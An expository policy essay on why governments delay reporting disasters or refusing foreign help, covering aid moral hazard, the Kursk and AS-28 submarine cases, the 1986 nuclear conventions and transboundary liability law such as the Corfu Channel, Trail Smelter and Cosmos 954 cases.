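A government that expects others to pay for a disaster may take less care to prevent it or may exaggerate its losses, as a farmer might if promised the full price for a sick flock. Economists call this moral hazard. Donors create another problem when they choose whom to help for political reasons. Most of the evidence comes from floods, storms and famines, because governments have received disaster aid for decades but have rarely received anything for giving a warning.

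### The Samaritan's dilemma

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described what he called the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor who cares about victims will help them whether or not their government took precautions. The government knows this, so it has less reason to take any.

Suppose a country has a one-in-five chance of a serious flood, which would do damage of 100 without embankments and 20 with them. The embankments cost 12. If no aid is coming, the government's expected cost is 20 if it does nothing and 12 + 4 = 16 if it builds, so it builds. If donors always cover 60% of the damage, the government's expected cost is 0.2 × 40 = 8 if it does nothing and 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 13.6 if it builds, so it doesn't build. The donors' expected bill is then 12, compared with 2.4 if the government had built the embankments.

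Donors would like to threaten to give nothing to a government that has not built embankments, but the threat is not credible because few would carry it out while people were stranded on their roofs. WHO has a similar commitment problem in Malani and Laxminarayan's model, where it cannot credibly promise extra help.

Paying for protection in advance works better. If donors contribute 6 towards the embankments, building costs the government 7.6 on average, just under 8, and the donors' expected bill falls to 8.4. A deductible, which leaves the first part of any loss with the government, is less promising in this example. The government would not choose to build until the deductible reached about two-thirds of the unprotected damage, and few poor countries could bear that.

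Rewarding a government for reporting an accident can also weaken its incentive to prevent one. Suppose that spending 12 on laboratory safety cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 4%, and that an accident costs the country 100. The spending saves 16 on average, more than it costs. But if the government expects 30 for reporting an accident, the accident's net cost falls to 70, and safety saves only 0.16 × 70 = 11.2, less than it costs. Any reward above 25 undermines safety here, yet the reward in the earlier reporting example had to exceed 30. Donors could resolve this conflict by also paying half the cost of safety. Even with a reward of 40, the government would then spend 6 on safety and save 9.6.

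### Cohen and Werker's model of disaster aid

Cohen and Werker (2008), in *The Political Economy of "Natural" Disasters*, extended this reasoning to governments that may not care much about the victims. They had set out the model in a working paper, *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration* (2004). In the model, a government divides its money between disaster protection and other uses before it knows whether a disaster will strike. It values its people's welfare, its political strength and the money it keeps. If disaster strikes, aid agencies give until another dollar would do more good elsewhere.

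The agencies therefore bring a neglected population up to roughly the same level of welfare, however little the government spent beforehand. Cohen and Werker call the resulting neglect the bailout effect. A corrupt government may even profit from neglect, which they call the racket effect. Let d be the government's spending on protection per person, d* the level to which agencies will raise it, c the share of late aid lost to inefficiency, and z the share the government steals. The agencies must send

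(d* − d) / [(1 − c)(1 − z)]

per person, and the government keeps a fraction z of that. With d* = 100, c = 0.2 and z = 0.1, a government that spent 60 would attract about 56 in aid and steal 5.6. One that spent only 20 would attract 111 and steal 11. Where the victims support the opposition, the government has still less reason to protect them.

The supporting evidence is mostly illustrative. Libya, which could expect little foreign help, recorded one natural disaster between 1969 and the early 2000s, while neighbouring Algeria recorded 43. But Algeria had six times as many people. Cohen and Werker also warn that isolated states have reasons to under-report disasters, so they did not attempt a formal statistical test. North Korea and Sudan were also isolated, yet suffered devastating famines.

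### Aid and deaths from storms

Raschky and Schwindt (2009), in *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, tested whether disasters killed more people in countries that had received more aid per person in the previous year. They analysed 292 storms, 1,125 floods and 367 earthquakes between 1980 and 2002, controlling for factors such as income, population, exposure to the hazard and the strength of the event. For storms, the coefficient on the logarithm of aid was 0.79, which implies that 10% more aid went with roughly 8% more deaths. They found no clear effect for floods or earthquakes.

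Donors may give more to countries that are vulnerable anyway. To address this, Raschky and Schwindt also predicted each country's aid from how often it voted with the United States at the UN and from its oil and gas resources. The coefficient for storms rose to 1.27. But oil wealth could affect storm deaths in ways other than through aid, and the original result lost its statistical significance when they accounted for colonial history.

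The effect makes sense for storms because international agencies often supply the forecasts, and a government can save many lives cheaply by passing the warnings on. The extra deaths may therefore be due to poor public warnings as much as to weak buildings.

A later study by the same economists, *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma* (2016), covers 5,089 disasters in 81 developing countries and finds that past aid discouraged protection, especially in poorer countries with weak political institutions. Both studies measure past foreign aid, not the rescue a government expected after a particular disaster. The 2009 study also uses a database whose criteria for listing an event include a government's declaration of emergency or appeal for help. Aid-dependent governments have more reason to declare emergencies, appeal for help and count their dead, so better reporting could explain some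 of the apparent harm.

Governments also neglect prevention when no foreign aid is involved. Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) summarises Healy and Malhotra's research on US elections, which found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in future damage avoided. Cutting off foreign relief would not change this electoral incentive to neglect preparedness.

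Cohen and Werker recommend that donors pay for prevention and require governments to match relief with their own money. Raschky and Schwindt favour help in kind, such as a dike or an early warning system, because a government cannot easily divert it to other uses. The argument for help in kind is largely theoretical, and neither pair tested its proposals. The European Union pays only part of the cost of a livestock outbreak, which resembles a deductible, but nobody has isolated the effect of this on prevention.

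Another of Cohen and Werker's proposals would be risky for early warning. They suggest paying governments for avoiding disasters, or automatically withdrawing some aid after a disaster with many deaths. *On the Optimal Design of Disaster Insurance in a Federation* reaches a similar result for payments from a central government to its states, but expresses doubt that the central government could commit to them. Even if donors could commit, a government would lose money by admitting deaths, so someone else would need to count them.

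### Inflated figures

Governments have a reason to adjust the figures their aid depends on. In the early 1980s, Somalia claimed to be sheltering well over a million refugees from Ethiopia. Donors thought there were far fewer, and the two sides agreed to plan for 700,000, a figure based as much on bargaining as on counting.

Governments can also misstate where the need is. During the mass killing of Hutu in Burundi in 1972, the Tutsi-led government requested humanitarian aid only for the capital and areas it had designated as stricken. According to Cohen and Werker, these were important Tutsi constituencies.

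More systematic evidence comes from national income statistics. The World Bank's International Development Association gives grants and cheap loans to countries below an income threshold. After a country rises above it, total aid falls on average by more than half relative to national income. In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) examined incomes reported around the threshold in old printed editions of the World Bank's figures. They found patterns consistent with governments understating income, but only among countries that depended on aid. The result depended somewhat on which countries they included.

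No such pattern appeared in the revised figures the Bank published later. Revision seems to remove the distortion, but often only after donors have used the first figures. An emergency fund has the same problem, because it must pay before anyone can audit the death count. It could pay a small sum when notified and the rest after an independent check, or reserve the right to reclaim money.

### Hidden famines

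In some of the best-known cases of manipulation, governments play down an emergency rather than exaggerate it. In 1985 Sudan had a famine comparable to Ethiopia's, but its government presented conditions as normal. *No relief* (Grossman, 2024) explains that the government feared exposing the failure of its farm policies and spoiling the country's image as a regional breadbasket. The government asked for aid only when it could no longer deny the famine. In 2005 Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, denied that his country had a famine and accused aid agencies of exaggerating.

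Governments now often dispute famine classifications. Under the main international system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, famine means that at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or from malnutrition and disease. In August 2024 the system's review committee found famine at Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur. Sudan's government rejected the finding, and in December it suspended its participation in the system just before a new report found that famine had spread. The experts published the report anyway, so independent findings can be released despite a government's objection. But the experts still need data from inside the country, which a government can make hard to collect.

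Grossman attributes such secrecy to leaders' concern about how competent they look to donors. Few people blame a government for an earthquake or a flash flood, but a drought takes months to become an emergency, so a request for help suggests that officials failed to act. Leaders may give up emergency aid, which mostly goes through charities, to protect their chances of receiving development aid, which they can control more easily.

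To test this, Grossman collected government responses to more than 500 floods and droughts in poorer countries between 1989 and 2019. Governments declared an emergency in 32% of cases and requested aid in 27%. After allowing for the size of the disaster and other differences, they were 14 percentage points more likely to declare an emergency for a flood than for a drought, and 15 points more likely to request aid. These gaps appeared even though the average drought had affected a larger share of the population. Ratings of political and economic risk also worsened after governments declared emergencies or requested aid for slow disasters, but not for fast ones.

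Grossman counts epidemics among the slow disasters, although the data do not include them. If the argument holds for outbreaks, a government that reports one loses some of its reputation as well as trade, and emergency aid may not make up for either. A reward for speed could help, because a prompt report would then be seen as a sign of competence. It would also remove the reason to inflate deaths, although a government might then falsify the date it detected the outbreak. Kenya's planned bonus from the United States includes targets for speed, but there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

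### News coverage and US relief

A storm in India reportedly killed 278 people in May 1999, on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. US network news did not cover the storm, and the US government gave its victims no relief. A year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

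Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), studied whether this was a general pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would be misleading. They instead used two factors that crowd out foreign news but are unrelated to how badly a country needs help: the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which is based on how many minutes each day's broadcasts gave to their top three items.

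Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to receive US relief, compared with an average chance of 19%. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. News coverage made little difference for the largest disasters, which would have received relief anyway. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, though the margin of error was wide.

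The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics. These figures predate social media, but Fetzer and Garg (2025), using 135 million articles published since 2016, find that coverage is still heavily skewed towards certain disasters, notably earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. A government that reports six unexplained illnesses is unlikely to attract the attention that brings relief, and any attention it does attract may also frighten tourists and buyers.

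### Allies, oil and uncertain payment

Evidence on alliances is more mixed. Eisensee and Strömberg found no significant effect of a formal US alliance once they allowed for lasting differences between countries, but this method can detect an effect only where an alliance changed, as Iran's did in 1979. *Determinants of International Emergency Aid* (Fink and Redaelli, 2009) examined more than 400 disasters and concluded that political and strategic factors played a crucial role alongside need. Raschky and Schwindt report that Fink and Redaelli also found that oil exporters were more likely to receive emergency aid. Raschky and Schwindt themselves found that donors used cash and direct government-to-government aid to signal strategic interests, and used aid in kind and international organisations to limit misuse in badly governed countries.

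A government that cannot predict whether donors will pay has to discount the promise. In the earlier reporting example, a guaranteed reward of 40 was enough because the government needed only more than 30. If the government thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving the money, a promise of 40 is worth 24, and donors would have to promise more than 50. At a 20% chance, close to the share of disasters that received US relief, they would have to promise more than 150. A poor country with no oil and no powerful ally may expect the worst odds, even if its warning would be the most useful.

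Rules fixed in advance can reduce this uncertainty. The African Union's insurer, African Risk Capacity, calculates its drought payments from satellite rainfall data, which a finance ministry cannot inflate and which do not depend on a country's alliances. But the calculation can be wrong. During a severe drought in 2016, the agency's model at first showed that Malawi was owed nothing, partly because it assumed that farmers grew a different type of maize. After a review, the agency agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the government had declared a disaster. The drought policies have tested objective triggers, but not whether such triggers lead governments to give warning sooner.

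Donors can also bypass a government they do not trust. *The Story of a Hurricane* (Fitch-Fleischmann and Kresch, 2020) finds that in the three years after Hurricane Mitch struck Nicaragua in 1998, charities gave help where the storm had been worst, while the government's aid did not follow the storm's severity. Bypassing the government reduces theft and favouritism, but it reduces what officials gain by asking for help. Donors could send relief directly to victims and pay the treasury a separate, fixed sum for prompt notice. The sum would need to be certain enough to influence the government's decision, while the amount of later relief could still depend on need.

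## Offers of technical help: the Kursk, the AS-28 and the nuclear assistance convention

Unlike money, technical help requires a government to let foreign rescue teams near the disaster, where they may see military secrets or discover that its own services have failed. When the Russian nuclear submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, Russia turned down foreign help for days, and all 118 men aboard died. Five years later, a small Russian submarine, the AS-28, became trapped off the Pacific coast. Russia asked for help within about a day, and a British team freed the crew.

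### The loss of the Kursk

On Saturday 12 August the Kursk was taking part in a naval exercise in the Barents Sea, off Russia's north-western coast. Shortly before 11:30 a.m. Moscow time, a practice torpedo exploded in the bow. About two minutes later several warheads went off, and the submarine sank in just over 100 metres of water. Sailors on a nearby cruiser felt the explosion and reported it, but fleet headquarters did nothing. According to the rescue service's own account, given in Kudrik (2000) for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, its chief received a call at 17:00 and his main rescue ship left port that night.

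On Sunday evening a Russian rescue submersible found the wreck, apparently by colliding with it. The fleet's commander, Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, told reporters the same day that the exercise had been a success.

Norway's radiation authority heard rumours of an accident at 09:50 on Monday, according to its own record, *The Kursk Accident* (Amundsen, Lind and colleagues, 2001). Within a few hours it had passed them to the other Nordic countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Norwegian embassy in Moscow relayed Russia's confirmation at about 16:30, some 55 hours after the explosions. Russian officials told the public that day that everyone aboard was alive and falsely claimed to be in contact with the crew.

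Also on Monday, Norway's Rear-Admiral Einar Skorgen called Popov on a special hotline and offered to coordinate Western help. Popov thanked him and said he did not need help, The Independent reported. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, sent a similar offer to his Russian counterpart, though Csongos (2000) quotes a Pentagon warning that American equipment might not fit the Russian submarine.

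Russian crews tried 14 times to dock two submersibles with the escape hatch in the Kursk's stern and failed each time. One submersible's support ship had been out of service since 1994, so the navy brought it on a floating crane that could not launch it in the open sea. The other submersible's batteries normally took 13 to 14 hours to recharge.

Russia asked Britain and Norway for help on Wednesday 16 August, according to a Foreign Office statement in The Independent's *No sign of life on stricken sub*. RFE/RL's *Russia* (2000) gives the same date, while Amundsen and colleagues put President Vladimir Putin's decision on Thursday. Britain had already moved its rescue submarine, the LR5, to Norway to save time.

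A Norwegian diving ship reached the site on the evening of Saturday 19 August, a week after the explosions, and the LR5 arrived at about the same time. Russian officers said that nobody was alive and that they no longer needed the LR5. They let the Norwegians examine only the stern. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Kursk Accident* records that divers opened the outer hatch early on Monday and that bubbles briefly raised hopes of air below. Later that morning the divers opened the inner hatch and found the compartment flooded.

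### Could earlier help have saved anyone?

Twenty-three men survived the explosions and gathered in the ninth compartment, at the stern. One of their officers, Dmitri Kolesnikov, wrote notes at 13:15 and 15:15, so he was still alive almost four hours after the explosions. Investigators concluded that the men later dropped an oxygen-generating cartridge into oily water, and that the resulting fire used up their remaining air.

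Estimates of how long they lived vary widely. Russia's prosecutor general said that all of them died within eight hours, while an admiral on the naval staff thought some had lived for up to three days. Kramer (2000), in *The Sinking of the Kursk*, suggested that 15 to 20 men might have been alive for part or all of the first week, and that prompt Western help could plausibly have saved a few. He wrote in September 2000, before divers had recovered any notes or bodies, and relied on signs that pockets of air had remained. The evidence from the compartment supports the prosecutor's estimate, although that estimate also suited the navy because it meant that the delay had caused no deaths. The latest note that investigators described was written about six hours after the sinking, though Kudrik mentions unofficial reports of an entry dated 15 August.

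Foreign rescuers also needed time to get there. The diving ship arrived a little over three days after Russia's request, and the divers took another day and a half to open both hatches. If Russia had asked at 17:00 on the first day, when its own rescue chief got his call, a ship on the same schedule would have arrived late on 15 August. That was almost three and a half days after the explosions, when everyone aboard would have been dead even by the admiral's estimate.

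Foreign help would therefore probably have saved nobody unless it had arrived much sooner than it did. This does not excuse the refusal, because Russian officials could not have known on Monday that the men were dead, and they were telling the public that they were alive.

### Why Russia refused

Secrecy explains the limits Russia put on foreign divers better than it explains Russia's change of mind about accepting help. According to a reference article from EBSCO, Russia did not want NATO forces to get access to a top-secret ship. Russia's later conduct fits this. When it hired a Norwegian company to help recover bodies that October, foreign divers helped cut through the hull, but only Russians went inside. However, the Kursk was just as secret on Wednesday, when Russia accepted help, as it had been on Monday.

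Faith in Russian equipment could explain the change, because the equipment had failed repeatedly by Wednesday. Even on the following Sunday, according to The Independent, Deputy Prime Minister Ilya Klebanov argued that the LR5 would fail too because it was similar to Russia's own craft. But the fleet had reasons for doubt from the start. It had lost most of its deep-diving capacity for lack of money. In a document published by The Intercept (2019), the US National Security Agency judged that the Russians had no means of reaching the crew once they had found the submarine.

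Prestige probably mattered more. The exercise was the navy's first on that scale in over a decade, and asking NATO members for help would have publicly shown that the navy could not rescue its own men. Officials blamed the failed dockings on a damaged hatch and a hull leaning at 60 degrees. But Norwegian divers found the hatch intact, according to RFE/RL (2000), and later investigators measured a lean of about 1.5 degrees. Skorgen complained that "outright lies" had endangered the divers, so the false information also made the help less useful once it came.

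The chain of command added to the delay. About 12 hours after the sinking, Popov told the Kremlin, and Putin, who was on holiday, heard the next morning. The military told him that it had the rescue under control and that a foreign vessel might have caused the accident, which was a reason to keep foreigners away. EBSCO suggests that Popov was afraid to give his superiors bad news. Skorgen's first piece of advice in *Learning lessons from the Kursk* (Skorgen, 2000) is to recognise that both military and civilian authorities take part in such decisions.

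Pride and fear of superiors seem to explain the refusal best. By Wednesday, repeated failures and an angry press had made it hard to keep refusing.

The delay in confirming the accident is harder to explain with the earlier arithmetic, which predicts quick notice when others are almost certain to find out. Seismic stations had recorded both explosions, and US officials knew by Saturday afternoon that the Kursk had sunk. Kudrik (2000) reported that week that people aboard a Norwegian research vessel had also seen what looked like a rescue drill. Either Russian commanders did not realise how much others knew, or they hoped to have good news before they had to say anything. Reporting an accident may also end an admiral's career, even when his country would do better to admit it.

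The offers of help cannot have hastened the first notice, because they came after rumours had spread. A standing offer might have. StrategyPage reported that the US Navy had offered rescue cooperation to other submarine-owning navies during the 1990s, and stressed that the arrangements had to be in place beforehand. No such arrangements were in place with Russia in August 2000. After Russia had accepted help, naval officials were still discussing whether foreign rescue craft would fit the submarine's hatches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Brings In Britain to Help Rescue Sub*.

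### The AS-28

The AS-28 was a rescue craft of the same class as one of the submersibles that had failed to dock with the Kursk. In early August 2005 it became tangled in part of an underwater listening array off Kamchatka, in Russia's Far East, trapping seven men 190 metres down. Russian ships could not pull it free.

Russia asked other countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, for help. Britain and the United States flew out remotely operated vehicles. The British one, a Scorpio with cameras and cutting equipment, reached the AS-28 first, and its operators used it to cut the cables while working from the deck of a Russian ship. The AS-28 surfaced on 7 August, about three days after the accident, with everyone alive.

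The margin was small. Craft of this class can support four people for 120 hours, which would be about 69 hours for seven people at the same rate. If Russia had waited four days to ask for help, as it did with the Kursk, the crew would almost certainly have died.

Several things had changed since 2000. NATO and Russia signed a framework agreement on submarine rescue in February 2003. That year NATO and an international group of rescue specialists also set up the International Submarine Escape and Rescue Liaison Office, which keeps information on available rescue systems and helps navies call them out. A navy in trouble no longer has to ask country by country who has a suitable craft and how to transport it. Russian officers had also taken part in a NATO rescue exercise off Italy in June 2005. The Russian government remembered the Kursk too, although Kramer had noted a month after the sinking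 that Putin's poll ratings had barely suffered.

Russia also stood to reveal much less than with the Kursk, so K in the earlier arithmetic was much smaller. The AS-28 had no reactor and no missiles. The listening array was sensitive, but the British team did not need to board anything, and Russian officers could watch while it worked. The Russian navy also knew the men aboard were alive, because it was in contact with them.

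Any of these differences could explain the quicker request, and two accidents are too few to separate their effects. Later cases provide a little more evidence. When Indonesia lost contact with its submarine Nanggala in April 2021, it asked Singapore and Australia for help the same day. Singapore sent its rescue ship within hours under an agreement the two countries had signed in 2012, so neither government had to negotiate terms first. Nobody could have rescued the 53 people aboard, because the submarine had broken up in deep water.

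Russia was much less open in July 2019, when a fire killed 14 sailors on a secret nuclear-powered submersible. The defence ministry announced the deaths the next day, and the Kremlin treated details of the vessel as a state secret. The comparison with the AS-28 is imperfect because the submersible did not need foreign rescuers, but it suggests that Russia was open in 2005 partly because it had little to hide.

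### The two nuclear conventions of 1986

States agreed general terms for help after nuclear accidents much earlier than they did for submarines. In 1984 the IAEA published guidelines with model terms that two governments could adopt in advance or when an accident happened. The guidelines were voluntary and had little visible effect on how the Soviet Union behaved after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Soviet representatives asked Swedish and West German experts how to put out a graphite fire, but the government declined the US government's offer of help.

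Five months after the accident, on 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others immediately, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and keep supplying information. The treaty covers any reactor anywhere, but lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

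The duty to notify applies only when a release across a border is likely. The Kursk's two reactors shut down and nobody measured a leak, so Russia could argue that it had never had to notify anyone. In the first hours, though, it could not be sure that the reactors had shut down and were not leaking.

Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a government may ask other states or the IAEA for help, whether or not the accident began on its territory, and must specify what it needs. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each state that receives a request decides whether it can help, and if so how much and on what terms. A government that gives prompt notice therefore has no stronger claim to help than one that gives it late.

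What the treaty does offer is a set of default terms, which the two sides can change by agreement:

| Question | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Who directs the work? | The requesting state has overall control on its territory. The helpers' own leader supervises their staff and equipment |
| Who pays? | Helpers may work for free. If they charge, the requesting state reimburses them |
| What happens to confidential information? | Both sides must protect it and use it only for the assistance |
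| Who speaks to the public? | Helpers must try to coordinate with the requesting state before releasing information about their work |
| Can helpers face arrest or lawsuits? | The requesting state gives them immunity for what they do as part of the job |

When deciding whether to charge, helpers should consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. States can opt out of the rules on immunity when they join, and some have.

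The rules on control and confidentiality reduce K, the cost of revealing a secret. In the earlier example, halving it would lower the necessary reward from 70 to 50. Russia got similar protection for the Kursk by restricting the divers to the stern, but its officers were still settling the limits with the Norwegians on the night the ship arrived. The treaty's confidentiality rule has an obvious weakness, since experts will remember what they saw and a rival military may not believe their government's promise not to use it.

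### How states have used the assistance treaty

The IAEA runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), in which states register the teams and equipment they could send. When a government asks for help, IAEA staff match its request to what others have registered, and the parties agree on a plan for the mission. Specialists may also help from home, for example by estimating a patient's radiation dose from blood samples. The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists radiation surveys, advice on protecting the public, and searches for lost or stolen radioactive sources among the services.

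Field missions are rare. In 2012 the IAEA responded to 34 events and offered its services in 17, of which 11 followed earthquakes or tsunamis. That year it sent three field missions at states' request, which reconstructed radiation doses, gave medical advice and helped to recover a radioactive source. Many of the offers were precautionary, so the small number of missions does not mean that governments were turning down help they needed.

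The best-documented requests have followed accidents with medical or industrial sources, some of them lost, stolen or abandoned. In December 2001 three woodcutters in Georgia found two hot metal cylinders in a forest and used them to keep warm overnight. The cylinders were strontium sources, and all three men developed radiation sickness. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in January, hospitals in France and Russia treated the worst injured, and a team recovered the sources in February. The sources had come from Soviet-era generators, so Georgia's government could ask for help without admitting much fault.

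Lost radioactive sources are far more common than severe reactor accidents, of which there were no more than five between 1993 and 2025. Governments reported 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside proper control in that period, about 140 a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. About 68% were unlikely to involve trafficking or malicious use. Most of the lost or stolen material came from equipment used in industry, medicine or materials analysis, which thieves may take for its scrap value.

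Countries that lose radioactive sources also tend to need more help. Almost every country has them in its hospitals and factories, but many have no specialists who can recover a damaged source or treat severe radiation burns. A country with nuclear power stations usually has its own experts and direct contacts with other nuclear states. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for instance, Japan received much of its foreign technical help directly from the United States.

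Secrecy may also help explain why states seldom request help with reactors. A team sent to a damaged reactor may see evidence of poor maintenance or of a regulator's mistakes, whereas the search for a stolen hospital device reveals little that its owner would want to hide. But serious reactor accidents are rare, and states with reactors have more expertise of their own, which could explain the small number of requests even if secrecy had no effect. Ukraine has been less reluctant to ask. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it has requested equipment through the IAEA to keep its nuclear sites safe, though it had good reason to publicise a danger that another state had caused.

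## Liability for harm across borders

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, can discourage a government from warning its neighbours about an accident. The warning may give them evidence for a claim against it, and without one they may never learn where the harm came from. But a warning also lets neighbours protect themselves, which reduces the harm and the compensation the government may owe. Which effect is stronger depends on the liability rule and on how likely others are to trace the accident anyway.

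### Three rules compared

Suppose an accident will cause harm of 200 in neighbouring countries if the government says nothing, and 150 if it warns them at once. As in the earlier reporting example, there is an even chance that others will find out without a warning, and the government needs a reward of more than 30 to report when nobody can claim damages. Assume for now that a liable state always pays. The figures are invented.

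| Rule | Payment after a prompt report | Expected payment after silence | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for all harm | 150 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | More than 80 |
| Liability only for harm caused by concealment | 0 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | More than 5 |
| 70% discount for a prompt report | 45 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | None |

Only liability for all harm makes silence less expensive than reporting here, because the government owes 150 if it reports and expects to owe 100 if it doesn't. Full liability would favour a warning if early notice cut the harm from 200 to 60, because reporting would then cost 60 and silence would still cost 100 on average. It encourages a warning whenever the share of the harm that the warning prevents is larger than the chance that nobody would trace the accident.

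Under the concealment rule, a government that reports owes nothing. If it stays silent, its neighbours must prove when it knew and how much harm an earlier warning would have prevented in order to claim compensation. The rule also does nothing to discourage carelessness, since even a reckless government can avoid paying by reporting promptly.

The discount works best in this example because a silent government still risks the full bill. A discount of only 20% would be too small, however, because reporting would cost 120 and silence would again be cheaper. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an enforcer can get offenders to report themselves by charging them slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. In this example, that charge would be just under 100.

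A discount can also be too large. In the earlier example of laboratory safety, spending 12 would cut the chance of the accident from 20% to 4%. If all the harm falls abroad, the government has a reason to spend the money only if a reported accident would cost it more than 75, because 0.16 × 75 = 12. If only liability counted, a discount between one-third and one-half would encourage both safety and reporting. With a 40% discount, the government would pay 90 after a report and would need a reward of more than 20 to cover its other losses.

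The US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies a similar bargain. A company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine, though it may still have to pay back what it saved by breaking the rules. Countries have no equivalent agreement with one another.

### The duty to warn in international law

The International Court of Justice applied something close to the concealment rule in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had not warned the approaching ships. The judges inferred this knowledge largely from Albania's close watch on the strait. They also ruled that when one state controls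 the territory where the evidence lies, the other may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, which reduces what a government gains by hiding its records.

The Court awarded Britain about £844,000, which Albania refused to pay. The two governments finally settled in 1992 for US$2 million.

In the Trail Smelter case, Canada was liable for the harm itself. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. Canada first agreed to pay $350,000, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In its final decision of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, provided that the evidence is "clear and convincing". This high standard of proof can favour a state that does not share its data. The tribunal reduced this problem by ordering the smelter to record its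 emissions and the weather.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cites Trail Smelter in support of a general duty to prevent harm abroad. Under Article 17 of its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the state where an emergency begins must notify the states likely to be affected "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and give them all relevant information available. Article 14 lets it withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith.

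The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another country through their "physical consequences". A leak from a laboratory would probably qualify, but an outbreak that began in wild birds would not, and harm that an AI system caused through computer networks might not either. The articles are not a treaty. According to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, though some lawyers regard much of their content as existing law.

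The duty to prevent harm is a duty to take reasonable care. A government that was careful and gave prompt notice has therefore broken no rule and, outside special treaties, probably owes nothing. A careless government risks more by giving notice, because the notice may reveal the neglected repair or missing inspection that a claimant needs to prove.

The International Law Commission's non-binding *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) deal with who should compensate victims. They place liability mainly on the operator, such as the company that runs a plant, without requiring proof of fault. Industry or state funds would pay if the operator could not. According to the commentary, states have accepted liability of their own essentially only for activities in outer space.

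This arrangement spares the treasury most of the cost of an accident, so the government has less reason to hide one. But the company has more reason to hide an accident from the government. The arrangement also changes little where the state owns the operator, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl.

### Why nobody claimed over Chernobyl

Several European governments had grounds to complain that the Soviet Union gave late notice of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. They restricted sales of contaminated food and livestock, and Britain and West Germany compensated their own farmers. Some governments reserved the right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union, but none formally did so.

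The legal reasons governments and scholars have given are fairly strong. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main treaties on nuclear liability. Without a treaty, it was unclear whether a state had to pay for all the harm from a reactor or only for harm caused by the state's carelessness. No court could hear the case unless the Soviet government consented. Much of the loss came from precautions, and countries had set different limits for radiation in food, so Moscow could argue that some had overreacted.

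There were political reasons too. Governments with their own reactors were reluctant to set a precedent that might one day cost them large sums. They also wanted Soviet cooperation on reactor safety and better relations with Mikhail Gorbachev's government.

Soviet officials could not have been sure in the first two days that no claims would follow. The lack of claims is therefore better evidence about what the next government should expect than about why Moscow delayed.

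### Cosmos 954

The clearest payment from one state to another followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that used radar to track warships and carried a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Canadian claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), sets out what the Soviet government disclosed and when.

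| Date | What Moscow disclosed |
|---|---|
| November 1977 | The launch, in a routine notice to the UN two months after it took place |
| Before the crash | Nothing to Canada |
| 24 January 1978, after the crash | Parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands; the reactor should have burned up; any pollution would be slight and local |
| 21 March 1978 | The type of nuclear fuel and the basic design of the reactor |
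| 31 May 1978 | More useful technical details, and confirmation that debris found in the Northwest Territories came from the satellite |

On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador also offered to send specialists to help clean up and remove the debris, some of which proved radioactive enough to kill. Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers to their questions about the reactor. They had to repeat the questions several times, and the two written replies took 8 and 18 weeks.

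Canada spent almost C$14 million and claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis, explains that the claim covered only costs beyond what the government would have paid for staff and equipment anyway, and left out interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of what Canada spent. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

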